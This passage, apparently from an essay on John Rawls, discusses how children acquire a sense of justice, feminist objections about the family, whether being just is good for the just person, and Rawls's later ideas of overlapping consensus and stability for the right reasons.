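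In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, Blake, McAuliffe, Corbit and colleagues (2015) studied 866 pairs of children aged four to fifteen. One child in each pair could accept or refuse a division of sweets, and if she refused, neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies refused divisions that gave the other child more. Children in only three of the societies also came to refuse divisions that gave them more than the other child, and they did so at a later age.

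A child who throws away her own sweets so that another child cannot have more is acting as Rawls says envious people do. But if she thinks the division is unfair, she is showing resentment, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The children objected more readily to getting less than to getting more. Rawls needs people to object to both, because the doctors must refuse 150 and Ruth must refuse to be cheated. The differences between societies fit his view that upbringing and institutions matter, but they do not show that just institutions would produce the reactions he needs, because none of these children had grown up under his principles.

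Another weakness of Kohlberg's own research, as the psychologist Carol Gilligan pointed out, was that all his subjects were male. She found that the women and girls she studied were more concerned with care and with the details of particular relationships. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought that Rawls's theory had room for care, because people who want to be fair to everyone need a good deal of empathy. She was more worried about the families in which children were supposed to learn empathy.

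### Whether the family is just

Rawls named the family as one of the institutions to which principles of justice apply, but he did not explain at length what his principles would mean for it, as he did for constitutions, courts and markets. Okin (2004) observed in *Justice and Gender* that he assumed families are just when he stated his first law. The Australian political theorist Deborah Kearns asked in 1983 how a sense of justice could develop in an unjust institution.

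Suppose that Ruth's mother gave up her job to bring up the children and does all the housework, while her father decides how to spend the money. Both parents love Ruth, and she may well come to love them in return, since a small child probably responds to the care she gets rather than to the way her parents divide the work. Trouble is more likely later, when she begins to see the family as a small association with roles. She learns what people expect of a good daughter and, later, of a good wife. Her brother learns that someone else will do his share. Both are first learning to cooperate in an arrangement that Rawls's principles might condemn, and because they love their parents, they may not think to question it.

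Rawls answered his feminist critics in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). The principles of justice do apply to the family, he said, but only from outside. They protect the rights of Ruth's mother as an equal citizen against everyone, including her husband, but they do not directly regulate life within the home, just as they do not require a church to elect its leaders. Rawls agreed that women had long borne an unjust share of the work of raising children. If this was a basic cause of their inequality as citizens, he wrote, society should either equalize the work or compensate women for it. He seemed to approve of a law giving a wife half of her husband's pay, and he called it "intolerably unjust" that a husband could leave and take his earning power with him. Couples could still divide the work along traditional lines if they did so voluntarily and no injustice led to the choice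 or followed from it.

Okin welcomed these proposals but did not think they answered the objection. Children don't choose their families, and leaving a marriage is much harder than leaving a university or a church. Rawls had also said that people would not want principles of distributive justice to govern life inside the home, and she asked why not. Above all, he had not explained how children would learn justice in a home that did not have to be just.

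Rawls's proposals might still do more for Ruth than Okin allowed. If her mother owned half of the family's income and could afford to leave, her father would have less power over her mother, and Ruth would probably see her parents treat each other differently. A family is a harder case when the law protects everyone's rights but both parents sincerely believe that a wife should obey her husband. Rawls could say that the institution of the family is just here because the law is just, so the condition in his first psychological law holds. But Ruth grows up in a particular household, not in the institution as the law defines it, and every day she sees one parent give orders and the other carry them out.

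Rawls could also reply that his conception need only be stable enough, and that Ruth's school and football team would teach her what she did not learn at home. They might do so, especially if most of her friends came from more equal families. But according to his own second law, Ruth brings to the team the attachments she formed at home, and her brother may still expect one of the girls to wash the shirts.

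## Whether being just is good for the person who is just

At thirty, Ruth had the sense of justice that Rawls hoped for. At thirty-five she starts driving wedding parties at weekends for cash, and nobody would know if she left the money off her tax return. She declares it because she would feel guilty otherwise, and so pays about a thousand pounds a year in extra tax. Only a tiny part of that money benefits her through schools or hospitals. She still thinks the tax is fair, but she begins to wonder whether she would be better off with a weaker conscience.

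According to Weithman, she may also suspect that her society's institutions have indoctrinated her, since she knows that they encourage a sense of justice. Or she may keep her sense of justice but treat it as one desire among many, and decide case by case whether to act on it. If enough people did this, just institutions would lose their support even though everyone had grown up wanting to be just.

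Rawls therefore had to show that people would want to keep their sense of justice after considering what they would have to give up for it. In his terms, what justice requires is "congruent" with a person's good if it is rational for her to let her sense of justice govern the rest of her plans. He did not take this congruence for granted, even in a well-ordered society.

### The thin theory of the good

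Rawls held that a person's good depends on her rational plan of life. A plan is rational if it meets two conditions. It must follow the principles of rational choice, such as taking the most effective means to one's ends. It must also be the plan she would choose from among those that follow these principles if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. The theory does not specify what she should want. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that this is good for him if he would still choose it after such reflection.

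The "thin theory of the good" is the part of this account that does not rely on the principles of justice. Rawls had used it to draw up the list of primary goods before the parties had chosen any principles. He needed it again here because the question would otherwise be trivial. If Ruth wants to be just more than anything else, it is rational for her to be just. Rawls therefore gave no weight to her desire to be just for its own sake, and asked whether her other aims gave her enough reason to keep that desire.

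Ruth is not behind a veil of ignorance when she asks whether being just is good for her. She cares about her friends for their own sake, so she is not an egoist, and her concern for them counts as part of her good under the thin theory. Rawls said he was not trying to persuade an egoist to become just.

The British political philosopher Brian Barry asked why people who know all their own aims should consult a theory that must give everyone the same answer. Chow (2006) writes in *Congruence, Rationality and Teleology* that the most plausible explanation is that Rawls wanted reasons that would hold for every rational plan of life, whatever else it included.

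Rawls thought that people can change their desires only gradually, so Ruth also has to decide what sort of person to be. She can't keep her sense of justice during the week and put it aside for Saturday's wedding. If she is ready to cheat whenever she would gain enough from it, she has already given up her sense of justice.

### Two people and two ways of living

Suppose Ruth and her neighbour Daniel can each remain just or become someone who cheats when it is to their advantage. The first number for each outcome is how good it is for Ruth, and the second is how good it is for Daniel.

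| | Daniel is just | Daniel cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is just | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ruth cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Daniel is just, Ruth gets 4 by cheating and 3 by being just. If he cheats, she gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being just. Cheating therefore gives her more whatever Daniel does, and the same is true for him. They both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been just. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two gunners faced.

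Now suppose that being just is part of the good of each, so that cheating a just partner is worth only 2.

| | Daniel is just | Daniel cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is just | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Ruth cheats | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Daniel is just, Ruth now does better by being just too, because she gets 3 instead of 2. The same is true for Daniel if Ruth is just. Neither can gain by changing alone, so both being just is a Nash equilibrium. Rawls wrote that a just person's plan of life is "his best reply to the similar plans of his associates", and Weithman takes this to mean that Rawls was looking for such an equilibrium.

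If Daniel cheats, Ruth is still worse off being just, because she gets 0 instead of 1. Both of them cheating is also an equilibrium, so Ruth needs some confidence that Daniel will be just before she can count on the better result.

Hobbes's sovereign could also reduce the payoff from cheating from 4 to 2 by fining cheats. Rawls wanted the reduction to come from what people care about after growing up under just institutions. In section 86 of *A Theory of Justice*, he gave four reasons why someone who cheats just people would lose something she values.

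### Pretence, friendship and a shared life

One of these reasons is the burden of pretending. Everyone in a well-ordered society expects Ruth to act on the principles they share, so to cheat she must keep professing principles she no longer follows. Even if the dishonesty itself didn't bother her, as Rawls assumed, she would have to remember what she had told people and worry about who had seen her at the wedding, and she would lose the ease of someone with nothing to hide. She also couldn't tell herself that everyone cheats, as she could in a corrupt society. Pretending is easier among other cheats, which may explain why the 4 falls and the 1 doesn't.

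Pretending might not be much of a burden for Ruth, who saves a thousand pounds a year by leaving one line off a form. Weithman thinks the argument works only if she doesn't much want the money. For this he again relies on the self-respect that comes with equal citizenship, and adds that people can tell themselves they could often have earned more by choosing other work. That may be enough to stop Ruth wanting a grander car, but not to stop her wanting the money if she needs it to repair a leaking roof.

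Rawls's argument from affection has four steps:

1. Ruth needs her friends and family, and wanting to treat them fairly is part of caring about them.
2. In a just society, as Rawls's three laws predict, she becomes attached to a great many people and to the institutions themselves.
3. She usually cannot choose who will be hurt when she cheats. If she doesn't pay her taxes, her friends lose along with everyone else.
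4. The simplest way to protect the people and institutions she cares about is therefore to be just to everyone.

Ruth might consider sharing the money with her friends to make up for their loss, but Rawls thought this would become "a dubious and involved affair". The third step is true, but the loss to her friends is tiny. In a country of ten million people, a thousand pounds of unpaid tax costs each person a hundredth of a penny, if spread evenly. If Ruth has a daughter, she could give her the whole thousand pounds, which is far more than the daughter would lose.

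Weithman also sees this difficulty. A parent may care so much more about her own children than about acquaintances that she would scheme to have a rubbish dump put near someone else's house. He thinks Rawls would reply that Ruth mainly wants her daughter to be able to choose a satisfying life, and that a just society already gives the girl the liberties and schooling she needs to do so. But many parents who agree with this would still want the money for piano lessons.

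The argument from a shared life relies on what Rawls called the Aristotelian principle: other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and they enjoy it more as the abilities develop or become more complex. They also enjoy seeing other people's skill. Nobody has time to develop all her abilities. Ruth gave up the trumpet for football, but she can enjoy a good trumpeter's playing as something she might have done herself, and she can take some pride in it because she helps maintain the institutions that gave him the chance to learn. Rawls called a just society a "social union of social unions", a community made up of many smaller ones. He compared it to a game in which the players share the aim of playing well and fairly. In his view, Ruth can share fully in the life of her society only if she accepts the principles that hold it together.

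The Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman considered a simpler argument, that people would enjoy using their sense of justice because it is a complex ability. He did not think this was Rawls's own argument, and he objected that Ruth could develop some other complex ability instead, and that enjoying her sense of justice would not give her a reason to put it above everything else. Rawls's version explains why Ruth needs this ability in particular, because without it she cannot share fully in what other people do, but it still doesn't show that justice should come first.

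Chow (2006) points out in *Moral Stability and Liberal Justification* that a free rider can enjoy the trumpeter too. He adds that players usually want to win as well as to have a good game, and that Rawls did not show why the good game should come first when they cannot have both. Rawls could answer that a free rider would not feel that the concert was partly her own achievement. This seems true, but some people would rather have a thousand pounds than that feeling.

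### Acting as a free and equal person

All three reasons can be outweighed. Ruth might cheat only once, when she could gain a lot of money and would hardly have to pretend. If she could gain 40 instead of 4 by cheating Daniel, a loss of 2 would still leave her with 38, far more than the 3 she would get by being just.

Rawls needed to rule this out because his principles are supposed to have the final say when they conflict with people's other aims. If Ruth followed them only up to a certain price, she would not be giving them the place they claim. He therefore had to show that it is good for her to put justice first, and for this he turned to an idea from Kant. The argument runs roughly as follows:

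1. People in a well-ordered society think of themselves as free and equal rational beings, and they want to live in a way that expresses this nature.
2. They express it by acting on the principles they would choose if this nature alone decided the choice.
3. The original position brings about such a choice, because of the veil of ignorance.
4. A just person acts on the principles that the parties would choose there.
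5. For someone who understands all this, the desire to be just and the desire to express her nature are therefore in practice the same desire.

Suppose Ruth wants bus drivers to pay less tax than other people, only because she drives a bus. If she had become a doctor, she would want doctors to pay less. Her principle depends on an accident of her life, the job she happens to have. Her job has no such influence when she acts on a principle she would have chosen without knowing what it was.

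Rawls thought this gave justice its priority. If Ruth likes music, she can partly satisfy that desire by going to a concert once a month. But she does not satisfy a desire to put justice first if she puts it second whenever justice requires a large enough sacrifice. Rawls did allow that how fully people express their nature depends on how consistently they put justice first.

This shows what Ruth must do if she wants to express her nature, but not that she wants this more than anything else. She might wish to live as a free and equal person and still care more about paying for her daughter's operation. In Chow's thirteen-step version of the argument, the premise that would settle this is that realizing one's nature is a supreme good for a rational person. Someone who doesn't already agree with Kant could reasonably reject that premise.

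The second step is also open to doubt. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected to Kant that a scoundrel expresses himself in choosing a bad life as much as a saint does in choosing a good one. Rawls replied that the scoundrel may choose freely, but the principles he acts on do not express his nature as a free and equal rational being. Chow points out that Rawls is using "free" in a special sense, in which a person is free only when she acts on the right principles. Ruth may care a great deal about making up her own mind, which is freedom in the ordinary sense, without caring at all about freedom in this special sense.

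Freeman thought the Kantian argument was Rawls's main argument for congruence. Weithman thinks Freeman gives too little weight to the other three reasons and overlooks the choice in the table, where people compare a just life with a life of deciding case by case. But he also thinks the other reasons depend partly on people's wish to live as free persons. For example, Ruth won't mind having less money than she could get by cheating if she is satisfied with living a life she has chosen. On either reading, the case for congruence is much weaker if people do not wish to live as free persons.

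Weithman also notices that the Kantian reason does not depend on how other people behave. If Ruth fails to express her nature when she acts unjustly, she fails to express it even when Daniel cheats, so both the 4 and the 1 in the table should be lower. This seems to prove more than Rawls needed, since he was trying to show only that being just is the best reply to just people.

### Weighing the reasons

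Rawls admitted that he had no exact way to add up these reasons, so he made two comparisons. One was with utilitarianism, which can require people to give up more for the sake of others. He argued that being just is less likely to be good for Ruth under the principle of utility than under his own principles. This may help to decide between the two theories, but congruence could still fail under both.

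Rawls also compared the sense of justice with love. A just person may have to risk death rather than take part in an injustice, and it seems odd to say that this is good for her. He replied that people who love each other also take great risks, and that they do not usually regret their love when things go badly. Love would be safer in a just society than it is now, because other people's injustice would seldom harm loved ones. He concluded that if it is reasonable to accept the dangers of love now, it should be reasonable to accept those of a sense of justice in a just society.

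The comparison with love makes it easier to believe that something can be good for a person even though it may ruin her. But love also gives people company and affection, which Ruth doesn't get from the tax office. She has to see her fairness to strangers as part of her attachment to people she knows, as Rawls thought she would.

Rawls accepted that being just might not be good for some people, given their wants and their nature. Nobody could truthfully tell them that they would be better off with a sense of justice, and Rawls said that "their nature is their misfortune". He still thought society could require them to obey just laws and punish them if they did not. The parties in the original position would not agree that people need do only what is to their own advantage, because that would let everyone act as an egoist. Each person also benefits when everyone else is just, including people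 who would rather not be just themselves.

Chow finds this harsh. Rawls held that nobody deserves his natural talents, so it seems unfair to penalize people for a nature they did not choose, and Chow suggests they might even be entitled to compensation. Rawls could answer that the law punishes them for what they do, not for what they are like. He also held that satisfying a desire has no value if it conflicts with the principles of justice, so a man who is unhappy because he cannot cheat has no claim to compensation.

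It also matters how many people do not find it good to be just. A few tax cheats would do little harm, but Rawls conceded that if there were many such people, penalties would have to play a much larger part. Chow argues that relying on penalties would mean Rawls had failed to show what he set out to show, because fear would be keeping the institutions just, as in Hobbes.

### Whether rational people must want to be just

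Chow mainly objects that the Kantian argument conflicts with Rawls's own account of rationality. On that account, people's good depends on what they would want after careful and informed reflection, and reflection may lead them to want very different things. Rawls let the man who counts grass decide what is good for him, so Rawls cannot also say that every rational person must want, above all else, to express a particular nature. Chow thinks Rawls in effect became a perfectionist, someone who holds that people's good consists in developing their true nature, whatever they happen to want.

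On Weithman's reading, Rawls was talking about people who had grown up in a well-ordered society, and he thought its institutions would lead them to share certain desires, including the desire to live as free and equal persons. Rawls can therefore agree that rationality alone does not require this desire and still predict that people raised under his principles would have it. This prediction is consistent with his account of rationality, but it could easily be wrong. A devout woman raised in the same society might care most about obeying God and give little thought to expressing her nature as a free person. Rawls later came to think that free institutions would produce many people who disagreed about such things.

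Barry raised a more radical objection in *John Rawls and the Search for Stability* (1995), where he argued that Rawls did not need congruence at all. Rawls had already explained how people acquire a sense of justice, and people often do their duty simply because it is their duty. Barry thought Rawls had fallen back on an ancient doctrine that no act is rational unless it is good for the person who does it.

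Barry imagined wanting to travel round the world but being unable to afford it without acting unjustly. An ordinary person can think the trip would be good for him and still refuse to go. According to Barry, Rawls would have that person persuade himself that the trip would not be good for him at all, because nothing else could keep him from going.

But Rawls was asking whether it is good for a person to have a settled desire to be just, not whether every just act benefits the person who does it. Barry's traveller can regret missing the trip and still think he is better off as someone who would not cheat to pay for it. Chow adds that Rawls never denied that people can act for the sake of justice. Rawls just did not want stability to depend too heavily on their doing so.

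Barry's claim that people need no further reason to be just is harder to answer. Ruth might decide that her conscience does her no good and keep it for the sake of the people whom just institutions protect, including strangers. Rawls thought a society would be safer if its members did not have to make that choice, and this seems right, especially when being just requires them to give up a great deal. But if enough people would choose as Ruth might, a just society could last without congruence.

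## Overlapping consensus and stability for the right reasons

During the 1980s Rawls concluded that Part Three of *A Theory of Justice* did not fit the rest of the book. The society he had described protects free speech and liberty of conscience, and people who grow up with these liberties will come to disagree deeply about God, human nature and how to live. Yet the argument for congruence worked only if nearly all of them valued their own freedom in the same Kantian way. Rawls later wrote that his earlier view "fails to allow for the condition of pluralism to which its own principles lead."

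Rawls called a religious, moral or philosophical view that covers much of life beyond politics a "comprehensive doctrine". Catholicism, utilitarianism and Kant's moral philosophy are examples. He admitted that in 1971 he had not said whether his own conception, "justice as fairness", was one. Readers could easily think it was, because he had assumed that everyone in a well-ordered society would share a whole moral outlook along with the principles. For example, when he compared his society with a utilitarian one, he imagined the utilitarian one as made up of convinced utilitarians.

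### Why reasonable people go on disagreeing

Suppose Ruth's friend Hannah, a devout Christian, drives buses from the same depot. They disagree about whether a doctor may help a dying man end his life. Rawls listed several causes of such disagreements and called them the "burdens of judgment". The evidence about what dying patients want is complicated. Ruth and Hannah may agree that mercy and the protection of weak patients both matter, but give them different weight. Words such as "dignity" are vague. Different experiences also shape their views, since Ruth watched her father suffer in hospital and Hannah has a disabled brother whom strangers pity. There are strong moral considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value people care about.

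Neither woman has to be stupid, selfish or prejudiced for this to happen. Rawls used the term "reasonable pluralism" for the lasting disagreement that free institutions produce among people who think carefully and in good faith. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) called such diversity a permanent feature of modern democracies and argued that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society in agreement on one comprehensive doctrine. He later applied this to liberal doctrines, saying that a society united on a comprehensive version of his own theory would need oppression, just as one united on the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther would.

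Rawls could have reached this conclusion by looking at existing democracies, but Weithman thinks he had a deeper explanation. On this account, a well-ordered society teaches its members to see themselves as free to work out how to live, and when they do, the burdens of judgment lead them to different conclusions. So the better the society educates people in its own idea of freedom, the less likely they are to agree about the good life.

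### What had failed

Freeman thought the unrealistic part of Rawls's account was the Kantian argument, in which people want above all to express their nature as free and equal. Hannah, for example, believes that God made her to serve him, and that she becomes free by overcoming sin and submitting to his will. The principles she would choose behind a veil of ignorance may be good, but she ranks them below God's commands. She may pay her taxes as honestly as Ruth does without thinking that this expresses her nature.

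Weithman doubts that a religious case like Hannah's changed Rawls's mind. Rawls credited an article by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, which suggests a secular case instead. Derek Parfit had argued that a person's identity over time consists only in bodily and psychological connections, which can weaken over the years. Someone who believes this may see little reason to bring her whole life under one plan, as the Kantian argument assumes she will.

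Weithman also thinks Rawls's argument was damaged more than Freeman allowed. Rawls had said that Ruth could enjoy a trumpeter's playing as something she might have done herself. Hannah may enjoy the trumpeter too, but she thinks the casino next door degrades everyone in it. She accepts that the law should permit it but takes no pleasure in having helped make it possible. Rawls's later writings compare maintaining a just society to playing in an orchestra, an achievement citizens can be proud of together, but they no longer rely on citizens' enjoying one another's ways of life. Weithman adds that the argument from affection also becomes weaker, because Hannah's only tie to the gamblers may be that they treat her justly. She would then find it easier to cheat them for her brother's sake than Rawls had supposed.

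Burton Dreben, a philosopher who worked closely with Rawls, saw a different inconsistency. He argued that free people would come to disagree about the principles of justice themselves, which Part Three assumes they all accept. Weithman replies that Rawls seems to have considered this possibility only after he had begun to revise the theory. Weithman is more convincing about Rawls's reasons for the revision, since Rawls himself traced it to Part Three's account of stability, but Dreben may still be right that free people would disagree about the principles.

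Barry thought the whole revision was a mistake because there was nothing to repair. If people can do what is just simply because it is just, their disagreement about the good life matters less. This is a fair reply when the temptation is selfish, as it was for Barry's traveller, but it works less well for someone who sincerely believes that God requires her to restrict other people's worship. She would be giving up what she takes to be a duty, so telling her to put duty before advantage would not help.

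### A conception that stands free

*Political Liberalism* therefore addresses the new problem of how a just society can last when its citizens hold reasonable but incompatible doctrines. Rawls first presents justice as fairness as a "political conception", which people can accept without accepting any particular comprehensive doctrine. He then argues that people with different doctrines could all come to support it.

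According to Rawls, a political conception has three features. First, it is a moral view worked out only for the basic structure of society, so it does not cover how Hannah prays or how Ruth treats her friends. Second, it does not depend on any comprehensive doctrine. Third, it starts from ideas already present in the public life of a democracy, in its constitution, its courts and the usual ways of interpreting them. The main ideas are that society is a fair system of cooperation and that citizens are free and equal.

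The word "free" means less here than it did in the Kantian argument. If Hannah lost her faith, she might feel like a different person, but she would keep her vote, her property and her right to a fair trial. For political purposes, she is free partly because her rights do not depend on what she believes. She can accept this without thinking that freedom is the deepest fact about her.

Rawls tried to keep his conception of justice out of religious arguments, even when it conflicted with a religious demand. In 1302 Pope Boniface VIII declared that there is no salvation outside the church. Someone might conclude that the state should bring everyone into the church. Rawls answered that it is unreasonable to use the state's power to impose this doctrine, because that power belongs equally to all citizens, and many reasonable citizens will never accept the doctrine. This answer does not say that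 the pope was wrong about salvation, so Hannah could agree with the pope about salvation and with Rawls about the state. Rawls admitted, however, that one cannot always avoid implying that a doctrine is false.

Rawls must still explain why Hannah should put political values first when they conflict with her other values. Part of his answer is that political values are very great, since they include equal liberty and the social basis of everyone's self-respect. He also thought such conflicts would be fairly rare, because many doctrines in the history of religion and philosophy support a free constitution or at least do not oppose it.

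### Three routes to the same principle

Rawls hoped for what he called an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different comprehensive doctrines support the same political conception, each for their own moral reasons. His model case contains a religious view, a comprehensive liberalism such as Kant's or John Stuart Mill's, and a looser collection of values not organized into a system.

Suppose parliament is debating a bill that would allow only members of the largest church to teach in state schools. Hannah belongs to that church and would like more children to share her faith, but she opposes the bill because she believes faith has value only when a person comes to it freely. In her view, a teacher who joins the church to keep his job has not done what God asks, and neither has a child who learns its creed from him. Her religion therefore gives her a reason to want equal liberty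 of conscience for atheists as well as Christians.

Daniel is a follower of Mill who thinks people should try different ways of living and choose for themselves. He wants children to meet teachers who disagree with one another. He would oppose the bill even if everybody belonged to the church, because he thinks an unexamined faith is bad for the person who holds it. Hannah finds this rather insulting, but his view leads him to support the same liberty.

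Ruth cares about her family, football, her union and a yearly carol service, but she has no theory of how these fit together and has never tried to put them in order. She also thinks that a good teacher should not lose her job because of what she believes, and that treating citizens as equals matters more than whatever the church might gain. When political values conflict with her other values, she normally puts the political ones first, although she could not derive this ranking from anything deeper.

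All three support the whole principle, and none of them has given up part of what they wanted to win the others' agreement, as parties to a bargain might. They also do not have to agree with one another's reasons. Rawls left each citizen to decide how the political conception relates to the rest of what they believe.

The consensus partly fills the role that congruence was supposed to play. In his review *Paul Weithman, Why Political Liberalism?*, James Boettcher explains that on Weithman's reading, Rawls still needed to show that being just is each citizen's best reply to the justice of others. Each citizen now makes that judgment from within his or her own doctrine. In the earlier table, the value of cheating a just partner still has to fall from 4 to 2 for both Ruth and Daniel, but it can now fall for different reasons.

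### Truce and moral support

In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Suppose that after thirty years of war, with neither side able to win, the two churches in some country agree to leave each other alone. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it advantageous. He compares it to a treaty between two hostile states, which both observe because neither would gain by breaking it.

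Rawls's test for an overlapping consensus is whether its members would keep supporting the political conception even if their own group became strong enough to get its way. Suppose Catholics and Protestants make peace when each has half the population and half the cannon, and a century later the Catholics have four-fifths of both. If the Catholics tolerated Protestants only to avoid a war they could not win, they no longer have a reason to do so. But they will remain tolerant if they have come to think that forcing someone's conscience is wrong.

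Support that passes this test gives a society what Rawls called "stability for the right reasons". Citizens keep their institutions simply because they have thought about them and believe them to be just, so the society's stability does not depend on force, deception or bargaining power. This is a claim about the kind of stability as well as the amount, since a truce between evenly matched enemies might outlast a moral consensus. *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* (2026), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook on the Philosophy of John Rawls*, considers whether this kind of stability deserves the crucial importance Rawls gave it. Someone who has lived through a civil war might well prefer the truce. Rawls would say that equal citizens should not have to live under a truce that leaves the weaker side at the mercy of the stronger.

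Young, in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, doubts that an overlapping consensus is safer. He argues that Hannah's support will survive any change in her church's power only if she holds the political conception at least as firmly as the most important parts of her religion. If she holds her religion more firmly, she may one day decide that it requires her to withdraw her support. Rawls conceded that this could happen.

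Young asks for too much if he wants support that can never weaken, because Rawls claimed only that his conception would be stable enough. The constitution could survive a few people like Hannah changing their minds. But the objection does show that her support depends heavily on the content of her faith. A stronger faith will make her support firmer if it includes the belief that coercion is wrong, but if it includes no view on coercion, nobody can be sure what she would do with four-fifths of the cannon.

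### From truce to consensus

Critics might call an overlapping consensus utopian, because societies that have been through religious wars do not start with one. Rawls answered by describing how a truce could turn into a consensus over several generations.

Suppose the two churches write a constitution that protects worship and gives everyone a vote. At first they accept it grudgingly. Rawls thought it was important that most of their members have never worked out exactly how their religion bears on politics, because they can then come to value the constitution for what it does before they ask whether their doctrine supports it. It prevents the winners of the next election from taking away certain rights, so neither church has to fear losing them. People can follow the reasoning of its judges fairly easily. And because politicians have to argue with opponents and sometimes compromise, they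 get into the habit of being fair.

The result is what Rawls called a "constitutional consensus". Citizens now sincerely accept the rules of democratic government and some basic political rights, rather than treating them only as a truce. But they have not agreed on the ideas of society and citizenship behind those rules, and they may still disagree about how far free speech extends or whether the poor have a claim to schooling.

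In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls thought that democratic politics would then push citizens towards a fuller agreement. A Catholic party that wants a majority has to persuade Protestants, so it needs reasons that do not come from Catholic teaching. Judges deciding hard cases need some account of what the rights are for. Citizens who cannot read or are too poor to take part in politics will find that the right to vote is not enough. Political groups therefore develop conceptions of justice that cover the whole basic structure. If a citizen later discovers that such a conception conflicts with her religion, she may revise how she understands the religion, since she has lived under the conception for years and thinks well of it.

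The Catholic Church had long held that a state should favour the true faith where it could, but at the Second Vatican Council in 1965 it declared that every person has a right to religious freedom, founded on human dignity. In a 1998 letter, Rawls wrote that Catholicism since the council, along with much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, can support a constitutional democracy, though he excluded fundamentalism. The change in Catholic teaching is the kind he predicted, but it does not establish his explanation. The Church had also lost most of its power to suppress other religions by 1965, and it is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with the cause Rawls proposed.

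Boettcher suggests that this account may be circular. Rawls says that citizens can put political values first because an overlapping consensus exists, but he also says that arguing in political terms helps to bring that consensus about. The circle may not be vicious if both develop gradually, with a little fair argument producing a little trust, which makes more fair argument possible. But Boettcher points out that Rawls regarded this way of arguing as a moral duty. People would presumably have this duty before any consensus existed, so Boettcher thinks Rawls should have based it directly on citizens' respect for one another.

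### Three kinds of justification

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked whether citizens' agreement helped justify Rawls's principles or only showed that people would accept them. In his "Reply to Habermas" (1995), Rawls distinguished three kinds of justification.

*Pro tanto* ("to that extent") justification uses only political values. A philosopher sets out the political conception, gives the arguments for it, and checks that it can answer nearly all questions about the constitution and basic justice. The justification is provisional because a citizen may find that her other values outweigh the political ones once she has considered everything.

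A citizen fully justifies the conception when she fits it into her own comprehensive doctrine. Hannah does this when she decides that equal liberty of conscience follows from her belief about faith. Daniel has to do it separately, using Mill. A philosopher cannot do it for either of them, and Hannah can regard the conception as fully justified even if Daniel rejects it.

Public justification requires all the reasonable members of the society to support the shared conception from within their own views, and to take account of the fact that the others do too. It matters to Daniel as a citizen that Hannah supports the conception in this way, but he does not need to study her theology or find it convincing. Rawls thought that only public justification could give a society stability for the right reasons, and he added that even this justification is never final.

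Of Rawls's three kinds of justification, only public justification requires other citizens' actual support. A philosopher could complete the *pro tanto* justification in a society where nobody agreed with her, and could then complete the full justification for herself. Public justification exists only if other people give their support, and by reasoning alone she can show at most that such support is possible, or perhaps likely.

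Readers disagree about how much this last kind of justification adds. Yalcin (2015), in *A defence of public reason*, argues that the overlapping consensus shows only that citizens could give justice priority without going against their own reasonable doctrines, and does not justify the content of justice. *A Critical Examination of Rawls's Idea of Overlapping Consensus*, a doctoral thesis, goes further and argues that justice as fairness needs the consensus for neither its justification nor its stability. Rawls's account gives the consensus a limited part in justification. The arguments for the conception come first and are made without reference to anyone's support. The support then gives citizens good reason to believe that they are exercising power over one another on terms that each accepts.

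### Political in the wrong way

Rawls said that a conception of justice would be "political in the wrong way" if it were a workable compromise between existing interests, or if a theorist had tailored it to the doctrines people happen to hold. A theorist who needs the support of people who disagree deeply may be tempted to construct such a conception by giving each group some of what it wants.

Rawls used the list of primary goods as an example. Suppose a country has a large church that wants public money for pilgrimages, a small church that wants Saturdays free, and many other people who mainly want higher incomes. A theorist could ask what each group would demand and choose a list near the average, which might well win their support. But if the large church doubled its membership, the average would move towards pilgrimages, and the growth of one church would have changed what justice required.

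Rawls said that he drew up his own list by asking what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life, whatever they believe, and not by looking at existing doctrines. He thought the list was fair to the people who hold those doctrines and did not have to be fair to the doctrines themselves. He asked whether people with different views might come to support the conception only after he had worked it out. He hoped they would, because nothing in it required them to give up their religion or philosophy for another.

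This answers the charge of tailoring, but Rawls took his starting ideas from the public culture of democracies, so a critic could say that he had fitted the conception to democrats instead of to churches. Rawls would reply that he did not choose these ideas for their popularity. He took a constitutional democracy to be reasonably just and worth defending, and asked how to defend it to people who disagree about other things. This reply offers little to someone who thinks democracy is not worth defending.

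### Whose support counts

Rawls required support only from reasonable citizens who hold reasonable doctrines. Reasonable citizens are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them, even when this goes somewhat against their own interests, as long as others do the same. They also accept the burdens of judgment, so they do not try to use the state to impose their own doctrine on people who reasonably reject it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls wrote that a reasonable doctrine must at least accept constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law.

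A man who wants the state to punish heretics is therefore unreasonable in Rawls's sense, and his refusal to support the principles does not count against them. The obvious objection is that Rawls guarantees the result by choosing whose support counts. People who already accept the freedom and equality of citizens will support liberal principles, just as members of a temperance society will support a ban on gin.

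*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* lays out an argument in which this difficulty is easy to see:

1. For every reasonable comprehensive doctrine, some free and equal citizen holds another reasonable doctrine that is irreconcilable with it.
2. A constitution that requires people to endorse a particular comprehensive doctrine therefore fails a liberal standard of legitimacy.
3. There is a political conception with which no reasonable doctrine is irreconcilable.
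4. A constitution can rely on that conception without failing the standard.

The argument depends on the third step, which is probably false if "reasonable" means only "careful and sincere", because such people have wanted to punish heretics. If "reasonable" means "willing to accept a liberal constitution", the step is nearly true by definition.

Rawls can escape part of the objection because his definition does not determine how many people will be reasonable. He called a society well ordered only if unreasonable doctrines did not gain enough followers to undermine its justice, and no definition can guarantee that. If children raised under his principles regularly became zealots, the few reasonable citizens left might all support the principles, but the society would not be stable. Young makes the related point that the consensus can last only if most of the population is reasonable. Rawls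 also said he would not substantially change his earlier account of envy, and he still relied on people's tendency to answer fairness with fairness.

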